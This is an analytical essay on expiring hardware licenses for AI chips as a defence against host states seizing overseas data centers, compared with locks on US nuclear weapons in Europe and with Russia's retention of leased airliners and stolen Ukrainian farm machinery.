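# Expiring chip licenses as protection against the seizure of AI data centers by states

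## What an expiring license does, and what a state can seize

An expiring license for an AI chip is a digitally signed permission that lets the chip run for a set time or a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows down until a new permission arrives. The chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's data center GPUs are the best-known kind. The issuer, which signs and renews the licenses, could be a chipmaker, a government or several parties together. Researchers have proposed designs mainly to support American export controls. No accelerator is publicly known to carry such a license as protection against its host state, the country where the data center is located. Few writers have examined whether a license would make a host state less inclined to take over a data center, which is a separate question from whether it would stop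 smugglers.

Suppose an American company owns an AI campus in a partner country, and the partner government seizes it by decree. The foreign engineers fly home within the week, but the buildings, transformers, cooling plant and a hundred thousand accelerators remain. Each accelerator has a license that expires in thirty days. Until then, the government can use the campus much as the company did, if it can find people to operate it. After that, the chips stop working unless the government has persuaded the issuer to renew the licenses, stolen the issuer's signing key (the secret number needed to make a valid license), or found a way around the check inside the chip.

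How much the license hinders the government depends on the remaining term and the break time. The remaining term is the running time left on the licenses at the moment of seizure, here thirty days. The break time is how long the government needs before it can run the chips without the issuer. If the break time is twenty days, the government has to do some engineering work but loses no running time. If it is two hundred days, the campus sits idle for a hundred and seventy days while its accelerators age.

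### The license cycle

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) describes a version of the cycle that a chipmaker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software inside a device. The issuer writes a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the license, and an allowance, which Petrie counts in clock cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). The issuer then signs the file with the signing key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.

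When the chip starts up, it checks its own memory for a license. The license must name this chip, have a higher serial number than any license already used, grant a sensible number of clock cycles and have a genuine signature. If the license meets these conditions, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the granted cycles to a meter and begins work. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing. Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last a little under eight days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A thirty-day license for the same chip would need about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles.

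None of this requires a network connection. The chip contains everything it needs to test a license, so the owner of an isolated data center can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the issuer and load the returned files by hand. A lock that waited for a switch-off command would be easy to defeat, since anyone could unplug the network cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a "deadman's switch" that stops the chip when no new license arrives, because an off signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown location. In this later design, the chip also generates a new random number for each request, and the issuer signs a license valid only for that number, so no license can be used twice.

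Some designs do depend on a link. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with a 5G radio in the same package as the processor. Each time the chip passes a location check, it receives a short "execution lease" over the radio. If the radio link fails, the lease expires and this chip stops too. So far, the researchers have tested the timing of the location checks only in simulation.

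Petrie suggests making licenses valid for some days so that an honest owner whose connection fails has time to restore it, but a longer license also gives whoever seizes the site more time to use the chips. Owners may also hoard licenses, since the 2024 design lets a chip store several unused ones. Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that the old licenses are spent before issuing more. In both designs, a chip loses the unspent part of its current allowance when someone switches it off. An engineer could therefore wipe out a thirty-day allowance by cutting the power before leaving, provided the chips had no further licenses stored, and a government that knew this would try to keep the power on.

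O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, generalize the scheme to a license, a meter and a "throttling action". The meter could count energy or memory traffic instead of clock cycles, and the throttling action could slow the chip without stopping it. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip, is a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues also distinguish the digital license from the export license, a government's legal permission to ship goods abroad. A government can revoke an export license after a seizure, but revoking it would not affect how the chips run.

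### Four ways to take a campus

One party can own a data center, a second can run it day to day, and a third can have legal jurisdiction over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, points out that a government with a claim to jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily control it. Seizure here means a state taking that control without the owner's consent, by decree, coercion or force. A host state that bought the accelerators itself has nothing to seize, but a license would still bind it. Seizure can happen in at least four ways, and the license's effect depends a good deal on which one the state uses, because the issuer may not find out about the seizure and the state may have prepared for it.

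When a partner government nationalizes a data center, as in the scene above, it does so publicly. The issuer learns of it the same day and can stop renewing the licenses. But the government picks the date, so it can wait until the chips have just received new licenses. It can also train its own operators beforehand and press for long license terms when it negotiates the original contract.

A government can get much of the benefit of seizing a data center without issuing a decree. Officials can order the local managers, under threat of prosecution or worse, to run the state's jobs on the company's machines. The company still legally owns the data center, its staff still request renewals, and the issuer still grants them. The license meters how much the chip computes, not whose work it does, so it has no effect until the issuer learns of the coercion. Licenses protect least well in this case,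 and they may give a state that fears them a reason to prefer quiet pressure to open confiscation.

A new regime that takes power in a coup probably did not plan its takeover around the chips, so it inherits whatever time is left on their licenses. The company may still be on site and asking for renewals, and the issuer has to decide whether a renewed license would serve the company or the regime. With short licenses, the issuer must decide sooner and more often, at the risk of cutting off an owner who has done nothing wrong.

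Capture by an invading army differs from all of these because the host state is also a victim. Fighting is likely to interrupt the power, which wipes out current allowances. The staff may have fled, and the army may ship the accelerators to its own country. A state that has already gone to war and faces sanctions for it also has less to fear from further reprisals over a data center.

Whether a seizure is open or covert also affects how strong the lock must be. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale of adversaries on which covert attackers spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, while open attackers don't care about it. Pressure on staff is covert, and the other three are open. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that hardware that only shows signs of tampering could be secure enough where inspectors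 can visit occasionally. After an open seizure, no inspector visits and the captor doesn't mind leaving marks, so all that matters is how long the lock takes to break.

### What the state wants with the chips

A state may seize accelerators to run them, whether to train its own models, serve its ministries or army, or rent out the capacity. An expiring license limits that use to the remaining term plus whatever the state can get after the break time.

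A state may instead want to deprive the owner of the chips. An expiring license does not prevent this, because the owner loses the campus whether or not the chips still run. A state with this aim could also damage the campus without seizing it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services cloud facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026.

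A third possibility is that the state holds the chips to bargain with, and here too the license offers little protection. The state's leverage depends on what the owner would give to get the chips back, and a lapsed license doesn't reduce that, because the issuer can license the chips again once they are returned. The state can't use the chips after the license lapses, which may make it somewhat less patient in negotiations. It may also demand new licenses.

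The last motive is to study the chips or sell them. An engineer can cut open and photograph a locked chip as easily as a working one, and a state that holds thousands of locked chips has many on which to practice breaking the lock. A chip that needs a license from a hostile issuer will sell for little, because most buyers want a chip that computes, though a buyer who expects to get around the lock may pay more. How much a state can resell also depends on the hardware. Brookings observes that standalone GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

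So the license protects only against the use and resale of the accelerators. The buildings, power connection and cooling plant remain useful to a state that can find other chips. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, may be stored on disks in the same hall, and a state that copies them can run the model on its own hardware.

An expiring license also doesn't return seized chips to their owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens periodic authorization to the feature that lets the owner of a stolen iPhone deactivate it remotely. The comparison is fair, and both measures have the same weakness. Deactivating a stolen phone doesn't bring it back, so the owner benefits only if the prospect of a useless phone deters the thief.

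### Denial and punishment

That hope is an instance of deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by reducing what the actor would gain. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens consequences afterward, such as sanctions, lawsuits or an end to future chip sales. Punishment requires a decision after the event, often one that hurts the punisher too, and the seizing state may bet that nobody will make it. An expiring license has the advantage that it lapses if the issuer does nothing, but this advantage is smaller than it looks because the seizing state can pressure the issuer to renew, and may have hostages, oil or a military base to use as leverage.

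An expiring license deters by denial only if the state knows about it before the seizure, believes that its own engineers could not break it soon, and believes that the issuer would keep refusing to renew it under pressure. A license that the state discovers afterward may still keep it from using the chips, but will not have deterred the seizure. Licenses can also deter by punishment. If the issuer let the seized chips' licenses lapse and also refused renewals for other accelerators in the same country that the state had not seized, the second refusal would be a punishment.

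### What the proposals were written for

The people who designed these licenses meant them for purposes other than protecting data centers from seizure by states. CNAS recommends them first for enforcing export controls and later for policing international agreements on large training runs. Petrie's 2024 paper adds preventing theft and unregulated training. O'Gara and colleagues name theft and re-export, in countries where the risk of either is high, and *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise focuses on stolen and smuggled hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want licenses as one part of a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs.

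A design meant to stop smugglers can fail against a state that seizes a data center. Rajaraman and colleagues design against an operator who owns the chip and wants to run it outside an approved region. A nationalized campus stays where it was, so its accelerators would keep passing their location checks and receiving leases until someone on the issuing side decided to stop them. The carrier that runs the site's 5G cell might well be taking orders from the host state.

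Petrie's 2025 paper is the closest technical work on this question. It mainly considers a private group with perhaps a billion dollars to spend that tries to unlock chips in secret. It also considers an "ambitious" case in which a nation-state already has the chips and attacks them openly, but it does not address how the state got them or whether the lock might have deterred it from taking them.

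Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions seizure in one clause and does not discuss expiring licenses. It lists what the Gulf states might do if they came to think that Washington was not keeping its side of the deal: freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or "even try to seize control of the chips". Brookings's work on overseas data centers discusses the leverage that host states may acquire, their legal powers over companies and the danger of physical attack, but does not treat confiscation of the chips as a separate risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that remote disablement would concentrate power over other countries' computing in a few chip-producing states.

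This literature seems to contain no full analysis of expiring licenses as protection against seizure by a host state, so the argument has to be assembled from parts. It requires evidence on whether locks and withheld support have kept captured equipment out of use before. It also requires estimates of how long a state that controls a whole campus and has no fear of discovery would take to break the lock, and of what the lost running time would be worth to that state. Finally, it requires a reason to think that the issuer would keep refusing to renew the licenses.

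## Locks on American nuclear weapons kept in allied countries

In the 1950s the United States began storing nuclear weapons in allied European countries, some of them for use on the allies' own aircraft and missiles. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive, reports that the West German and Italian governments did not object or ask when or how the weapons might be used. American law required American troops to keep custody until war broke out, but in practice only a few guards kept a host state from taking a working bomb. The United States later built coded locks, known as permissive action links, into these weapons, partly because it feared they would be seized on allied soil. This makes the locks the closest precedent for a chip license meant to protect against seizure by a host state.

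### From token custody to NSAM 160

In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In Germany and Turkey they found allied aircraft ready on the runway, with nuclear bombs aboard and allied pilots in the cockpits. The details of the best-known story from the trip are uncertain. In it, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, asks a lone young American sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to take off without orders. The sentry says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead.

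Chet Holifield, who led the group, wrote to President Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) that the "fictional" system of custody risked unauthorized use. In a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, that for practical purposes the weapons had passed to friendly nations and "it was just a token custody on our part". Countries with unstable governments worried him most. Agnew had proposed an electronic lock, with the master control in American hands, "against the possibility of seizure of the weapons or a Colonel's Revolt". Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, may have had the idea first, in 1957 or 1958, according to evidence mentioned in Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link*.

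On April 6, 1961, the Kennedy administration issued a memorandum on securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use, according to FAS's *NSAM List*, an index of presidential memoranda. The administration decided to buy locks on June 6, 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. This memorandum committed the government to fitting locks to every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to fire it. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the highest national priority.

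In a memorandum attached to NSAM 160, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, keep American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, or prevent anyone from using a weapon after an organized group or a foreign power had seized it by force. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Protection after a seizure required a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to get around the lock, and no such weapon existed yet. Kennedy bought the available locks, though Wiesner had told him they could not fully solve the problem of seizure, and ordered urgent research on better ones.

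### How the locks work

Agnew's early design put a decoder deep inside the weapon, where it interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right code through a cable. The first electromechanical locks used a short number as the code. For bombs that could not easily be fitted with these locks, Wiesner described a stopgap in which a mechanical combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug, and the plug was stored in a safe that could destroy its contents.

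A captor can try to find the code or bypass the lock. A four-digit code has ten thousand possibilities, and someone entering one every ten seconds could try them all in about twenty-eight hours. Later locks therefore used codes of six and then twelve digits, and the weapon disabled itself after too many wrong entries.

Preventing someone from bypassing the lock was the harder problem. *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), a memorandum on visits to the weapons laboratories, describes the lock that Sandia was preparing for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. It offered no protection against tampering, and would delay an intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart by only two to four hours. Engineers at the Livermore laboratory were working on a more complex system designed to account for "an ally seizing a weapon", but they needed several years to perfect it and could not fit it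 to older weapons. They gave up on an indestructible lock and tried to make the weapon ruin itself if anyone tampered with it. Later types of lock developed from this work can leave a warhead unusable until the factory rebuilds it.

A delay of a few hours helps only if someone can use the time. In the report on its 1960 inspection, the committee asked for American vehicles that could evacuate warheads in an emergency, and for American means of destroying them if necessary. The memorandum on the Sandia lock does not connect the lock's delay to these plans, but the delay would give American forces time to retake the weapon or destroy it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff relayed Kennedy's order to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without his permission.

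The existence of the locks is public but their engineering remains secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much stronger the later ones are. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that even a captor with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed unable to set off the newest types without the code. In *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of one of its manuals, the Defense Department claims only that the coded locks "delay" a deliberate unauthorized detonation. Separate features disable critical parts of the weapon, either on its custodians' command or automatically after detecting tampering.

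### How the allies received the locks

Wiesner had offered Kennedy five versions of the program. The smallest would have cost $2.9 million and covered only the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which, at $23.4 million, covered all the weapons assigned to allied forces and all the American ones committed to NATO, including those on carriers in European waters. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a National Security Archive collection reprinted by OpEdNews, suggests that the smallest version was dropped "perhaps because it was considered to be inequitable". Putting locks on everyone's weapons would have avoided singling out any ally as untrustworthy.

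Holifield disliked this reasoning. He told Lemnitzer that NATO had never meant to treat every member alike, and he saw no need for locks on American ships, where foreigners could not get at the weapons. Lemnitzer feared that a device developed in haste could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear strike destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. The committee had found that the Americans at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach their commander in Paris.

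These American complaints are much better documented than anything the allies said. State Department analysts found most of the non-nuclear allies they studied, including Italy and Greece, "relatively satisfied" without a share in owning or controlling the weapons, and only West Germany "restive". That survey concerned control of the weapons in general, so it is weak evidence that the allies welcomed the locks. The locks took away little that the allies had a right to, since the weapons were American property in American custody. An ally that objected to a lock would have raised the suspicion that it wanted to use the weapons without American permission. A government that has bought its own accelerators can object to a license without raising any such suspicion.

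### Greece and Turkey, 1974

In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by Greece's military government. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members that hosted American nuclear weapons, came close to war. Thomas Reed, who became Secretary of the Air Force in 1976, writes in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that during a fight between two allies, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the tactical weapons had no coded locks and that some of the allies' commanders wanted the weapons. Reed does not name the countries, but the date leaves little doubt that they were Greece and Turkey.

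This was twelve years after NSAM 160, and by Reed's account the work took another two years to finish. Wiesner had expected the last installations by August 1964. Even in 1981, according to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

American forces reportedly took the bombs off Greek alert aircraft and moved warheads from Greek missile units into storage. If so, they dealt with the danger by moving the weapons out of reach, which they could do because American custodians were on site and neither host country tried to stop them. It is not publicly known how close any Greek or Turkish officer came to trying to take a weapon.

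### Incirlik, 2016

On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey that American forces also use, refueled fighters flown by the plotters. The government closed the airspace around the base, cut off its outside electricity and arrested its Turkish commander. The Americans ran their part of the base on generators for about a week.

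Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals from public records, estimated at the time that about fifty American B61 bombs were stored in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters at Incirlik. The American government neither confirms nor denies that any were there. No public evidence suggests that either side in the coup tried to reach them. A captor would have had to get past American troops, open the vaults, and then defeat the locks.

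Analysts disagreed about how safe this was. Defenders pointed to those layers of protection. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said it was impossible to know whether the United States could have kept control of the weapons through a long civil conflict in Turkey. Even if locks prevent a host state from detonating the weapons, it can gain leverage from holding them, just as it can from chips whose licenses have lapsed. In October 2019, as Turkish troops moved into northern Syria, the *New York Times* reported that American officials were reviewing plans to evacuate the bombs, and that one official described the weapons as essentially Erdoğan's hostages. Flying them out would have signaled the end of the alliance with Turkey.

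### How far the comparison carries to chips

No ally is publicly known to have seized an American nuclear weapon, so there is no known case of a host state testing these locks. It is also unclear how much the locks deterred seizure, because American soldiers and the threat of American retaliation protected the same weapons. The comparison can still show which of these protections a data center would lack.

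The largest difference is that data centers lack military protection. A commercial campus has security guards, but they are there to keep out thieves, and most would have to obey the host's police. The owner has no force to send and may not persuade its government to send one, so a lock that holds for two to four hours would be almost worthless. Delay alone can protect the chips only because accelerators lose value as newer ones appear. Unlike a warhead, an accelerator unlocked after two years has lost much of its usefulness compared with current models. The lock therefore has to withstand many months of attack by a captor who can work undisturbed.

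Destroying the chips would be hard to organize too, though with Petrie's designs departing staff could at least erase the current allowances by cutting the power. If a host government cut the electricity itself, as Turkey did at Incirlik, and the backup generators failed, it could lose the running time it hoped to capture. The owner would still want to be able to re-enable the chips in case it got them back.

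Someone who seizes a data center has many more chips to experiment on than someone who steals nuclear weapons has bombs. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe during the Cold War and a few hundred by 2015, according to Unredacted's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015), though the exact figures remain secret. One large campus may hold a hundred thousand accelerators. A captor could destroy a thousand of those in experiments and still have 99 percent of them, while a captor with five bombs would soon run out if wrong guesses ruined them.

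A nuclear lock has to hold every time, because a single working bomb in the wrong hands is a catastrophe. Training large models takes thousands of chips working together, so a single unlocked accelerator is of little use to a state that wants to train them. A chip lock can therefore fail now and then and still keep most of the computing power from the state, provided that each failure affects only one chip. If unlocking each chip took a technician one day, a hundred technicians would need a thousand days to unlock a campus of 100,000 chips. However, a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key could unlock all of them at once. Wiesner noted that different weapons could have different combinations, which limits the damage from one leaked code, whereas a single key may be used to sign every license on a campus.

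A warhead stays locked for nearly its whole life and needs a code only for its single use. Its owner loses nothing by keeping it locked in peacetime, and a captor gets a locked weapon. An AI accelerator, by contrast, is useful to its owner only while it runs, which it does day and night. It is therefore almost certainly unlocked when a state seizes it, and it keeps working until its license expires. The closer nuclear parallel is a weapon whose code has already gone out to the unit in the field, as Wiesner's scheme allowed in an emergency.

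When an expiring license runs out, the chips lock again without an order from anyone, which the first nuclear locks did not do. But the issuer has to keep renewing the license in ordinary times, so the owner of a licensed campus would have to worry all year about losing contact with the issuer, not just in a nuclear war, when Lemnitzer feared losing contact with a headquarters.

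## Airliners kept by Russia and tractors taken from Ukraine

American soldiers guarded US bombs in Europe, but commercial equipment rarely has that protection, and Russia took a good deal of it in 2022. The Russian government kept several hundred leased airliners after the foreign permission to fly them had lapsed. In occupied Ukraine, soldiers reportedly carried off farm machines that someone then locked remotely. Nothing on board the airliners enforced the lapse, and the lock on the farm machines had no expiry date. An expiring chip license would lock the chips when it lapsed.

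### How the airliners stayed in Russia

A leased airliner may have an owner in one country, fly for an airline in another and be on the aircraft register of a third, which certifies that it is fit to fly. Much of the Russian fleet was registered in Bermuda. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority (2022) counted more than 700 aircraft on its register that were flown by thirty Russian operators.

Butcher (2025), the High Court judge in London who heard the owners' insurance claims, described what happened in detail in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*. In April 2022 Russian airlines were flying 1,160 passenger aircraft, about 700 of them leased from foreign companies. Vitaly Savelyev, the transport minister, later said that the owners had wanted 595 back. The 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines in the London case were insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to a court summary, *Russian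 Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), so the foreign-leased aircraft as a whole must have been worth considerably more.

The dispute began with sanctions that the European Union imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24. They gave leasing companies until March 28 to end their Russian leases. The companies began sending termination notices and asking the airlines to fly the aircraft out. On March 5 Russia's aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying leased aircraft abroad, where the owners might have them detained. Russia banned aircraft exports from March 10.

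Two days later, the Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority suspended the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness in its *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022), effective 23:59 UTC on March 12, because it could no longer "confidently approve" the aircraft. For any in the air, the suspension took effect on landing. A later notice, *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness, of Those Bermuda Registered Aircraft* (2022), explained that up-to-date airworthiness data and approved maintenance were no longer available in Russia. The authority described the suspension as "legally grounding" the aircraft.

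The leased aircraft kept flying. Russia's parliament had approved Law 56-FZ on March 11, the day before Bermuda acted, and President Putin signed it on March 14. The law let Russia's aviation agency issue its own certificates to the aircraft. Under the rules that followed, an airline could register an aircraft in Russia without the owner's consent and without proof that it had left its old register. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids registration in two countries at once. On March 22 Savelyev said Russia had already moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register.

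If the export ban counts as the moment of seizure, the Bermudan certificates had two days left, and Russia needed four days to give itself the legal power to replace them. Nothing on board would have kept an aircraft on the ground in between.

The owners did better where another government was willing to help. Savelyev said that Russia had lost 78 aircraft abroad, and later said 75. AerCap, the largest aircraft leasing company, recovered aircraft in Turkey, Egypt and Taiwan, and Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE) recovered one in Mexico City. But the Dominican Republic let two of AerCap's aircraft leave. Another DAE aircraft flew to Hong Kong and back to Russia, although DAE had hired local lawyers and Bermuda's regulator had sent the Hong Kong authorities a notice. A data center never leaves its host state, so its owner would not get even these chances to enforce a permission that exists only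 on paper. The American export permissions for Emirati firms that end in April 2027 are of this kind.

### Flying without the manufacturers

Savelyev told Russian senators that the country would have no aviation if it gave up the aircraft. He accepted that Western companies would not service the planes again, because "we took someone else's property", and that the planes would leave Russia only for friendly countries. Airlines therefore had to maintain them in Russia or in those countries. Airlines cut off from a manufacturer can take parts from idle aircraft or look for middlemen in countries that have not joined the sanctions.

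In a plan of June 2022, the Russian government described spare parts as a problem that needed special regulation. It expected at least 70 percent of the foreign fleet to remain in service until the end of 2025, so it was prepared to lose up to 30 percent in about three and a half years. At the time of the plan, foreign-made aircraft carried about 95 percent of passengers.

Russian airlines carried 95 million people in 2022, compared with 111 million in 2021. Savelyev blamed closed airports for the drop. The state spent about 174 billion roubles supporting aviation, paying airlines according to how far they carried passengers so that they would not park their aircraft. In September 2022, Putin wondered aloud whether the aircraft would last one year, two or three. 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of London barristers' chambers, noted in June 2025 that most of the aircraft in the court case were still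 in Russia and carrying passengers.

Passenger numbers show that the Russian state got several years of use from the aircraft, which matters most for judging whether withholding support made them not worth keeping. The numbers are a poor guide to safety, because an airline can put off maintenance for a long time before an accident exposes it.

However, AirBridgeCargo, Russia's biggest cargo carrier, has flown none of its aircraft since March 2022. Most of its customers were in North America, Europe and Asia, so it depended on foreign business, unlike domestic passenger airlines. A state that seized accelerators to rent them out could lose its foreign customers in the same way, but it would not need customers to train its own models.

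### What the owners recovered

Russia eventually paid for some of the aircraft. Between August and December 2023, AerCap received about $1.3 billion in six settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer. DAE received about $119 million for aircraft it had leased to Aeroflot, the state-controlled airline. Savelyev had said in March 2023 that the government had allocated roughly 300 billion roubles to buy aircraft from foreign owners.

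AerCap put its remaining loss at $2.05 billion. The settlements had therefore covered about 39 percent of its total loss, which included aircraft left out of the settlements. Butcher found that AerCap had no other way to recover value promptly from anyone in Russia. He wrote that the Russian side was in a very strong position and paid the most it was willing to pay. Part of that strength surely came from having aircraft that still flew, because an airline that could carry passengers while it negotiated had little reason to hurry.

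The owners claimed on their insurance for the rest. Each leasing company had "war risks" cover, which included confiscation or detention by a government, and "all risks" cover for most other causes. The insurers disputed whether the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons or because the state had made them. On June 11, 2025, Butcher ruled that the owners had lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, when the export ban took effect. The war-risk insurers therefore had to pay, and American and European sanctions did not prevent them.

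Whether Russia had seized the airliners at all was open to argument. Savelyev, who had spoken in March 2022 of taking someone else's property, said on television in June that Russia had expropriated nothing and that the airlines were still setting aside rent in rouble accounts. A court took more than three years to settle what had happened and on what date. An issuer of thirty-day chip licenses would have to decide within a month whether a seizure had occurred, perhaps while the host government insisted that the owner's contract was still in force.

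Legal 500, a guide to law firms, puts the award at £809 million. *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026), by AerCap's lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Butcher later added about $240 million in interest. It also reports that the Court of Appeal has allowed the war-risk insurers to appeal the ruling on every ground they raised, but had not announced a date by mid-April 2026. The insurers argue, among other things, that the owners had not suffered a total loss if they could still sell the aircraft through a settlement.

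The insurers have also been arguing about who should bear the cost. *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* (Corry, 2026) reports that Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis had paid it $240 million. In May 2026 the High Court rejected their claim for contributions from the insurers behind the airlines' own policies. Mondaq's *Double Trouble* (2026) explains that they can pursue that money only by taking over the leasing companies' rights. The leasing companies' own claims under the airlines' policies were due for trial in autumn 2026. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* says the defendants would argue that Russian law bars the companies from claiming directly.

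Most of this money moves between companies outside Russia, so it compensates the owners without making the seizure less attractive to Russia. The case also gives a rough price for the risk. From a rate quoted to AerCap, the insurers calculated that a year's cover of $100 million against failure to repossess aircraft would have cost $900,000. The contingent war-risk cover that AerCap had cost $1,868 for the same amount. An expiring license would not bring the chips back, so it would lower the premium on a data center only if insurers believed it made seizure less likely.

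### The farm machines from Melitopol

The Melitopol story comes from a single CNN report, by Fylyppov and Lister in May 2022, and its source was a Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name. According to the report, Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied city and sent machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not use them because someone had locked them remotely.

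The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) and the German broadcaster DW repeated CNN's story without independently confirming it. Farm Equipment gave CNN's count of 27 machines worth almost $5 million, including combine harvesters, a tractor and a planter. GPS last placed the machines in the village of Zakhan Yurt in Chechnya. DW, also citing CNN, put the price of a combine at $300,000.

The accounts differ on how much of the equipment was disabled and who locked it. CNN said that none of it worked, while *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reported that "some" of it had been disabled. *Farm Equipment* credited the dealer with locking it, but Bossinakis, writing for the entertainment site LADbible, credited John Deere. Who locked it matters for chips because a dealer in an occupied city is much easier to threaten than a manufacturer in another country.

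CNN's source also said the captors were trying to break the digital locks. There seems to be no confirmed account of whether they succeeded or whether they sold the machines for parts. A locked combine's engine, tires and hydraulics still fit other combines, so a captor who can't start it can probably recover some of its price by selling them.

If the report is right, the lock made the stolen machines useless but did not prevent the theft. The soldiers probably would not have hauled the machines so far if they had expected this. The lock also seems to have depended on a signal reaching the machines, and the reported ability to disable chipmaking machines in Taiwan may depend on one too. A captor could block such a signal, a weakness that Petrie's deadman's switch avoids.

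### Paper permissions, locks and missing parts

Russia could replace Bermuda's certificates with its own because an airliner can fly regardless of who signed its certificate. People and governments enforce the certificates, and inside Russia they answered to the Russian state. A host state could also pass a law declaring its own chip licenses valid, but the accelerators would reject them because a law cannot produce the signing key. This is the best argument in the two cases for putting the expiry in the hardware.

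The paper lapse did hurt Russia, which lost more than seventy aircraft to detentions abroad and kept the leased fleet at home for fear of losing more. But those losses depended on the aircraft needing to travel, which a data center campus does not need to do.

The farm machines suggest that locking goods does not get them returned, and the case of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners supports this. Russia had banned that model from flying, so the aircraft were useless to S7, the airline that leased them. S7 asked to return them but had to wait eight months for permission. Tatiana Fileva, who had run the airline, said that the government decided which aircraft left. The government may have been more willing to release these two because they were useless, since it kept hundreds that could fly. But the airline also wanted to return them, and the state had little to gain from refusing. A state that seized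 a data center deliberately, and hoped to unlock the chips or trade them, would have less reason to let them go.

The evidence that missing parts and service reduced the value of the airliners is limited. Palazzo (2022) reported in *Bermuda suspends certification of Russian aircraft as island falls in line with British sanctions* that the suspension exposed the owners to a fall in the aircraft's value. That was a loss to the owners, who could no longer show a buyer a valid certificate, and it doesn't measure how much less useful the aircraft became to Russia. The settlement prices don't measure this either, because Russia's bargaining position held them down. The best evidence is the Russian government's forecast that up to 30 percent of the foreign fleet might be out of service by the end of 2025. The government kept the aircraft despite expecting that loss, because the alternative was to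 lose most of its passenger fleet at once.

### How chips differ

An airliner's engines need regular overhauls, its brakes and tires wear out, and a missing part can ground it. An accelerator has few moving parts and doesn't need comparable regular overhauls. Accelerators do fail, as do the pumps, fans and power supplies around them, but other manufacturers make substitutes for many of those supporting parts.

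A state that seized a campus could also take spares from it. If 5 percent of the accelerators failed each year and the state could replace none of them, a campus of 100,000 would still have about 90,000 working after two years. One failed engine grounds a whole aircraft, but a data center can often move work from a failed machine to others. The state would stop receiving the manufacturer's software updates, but installed programs would continue to run. Withholding parts and support would therefore probably hurt a seized campus even more slowly than it hurt Russia's airlines.

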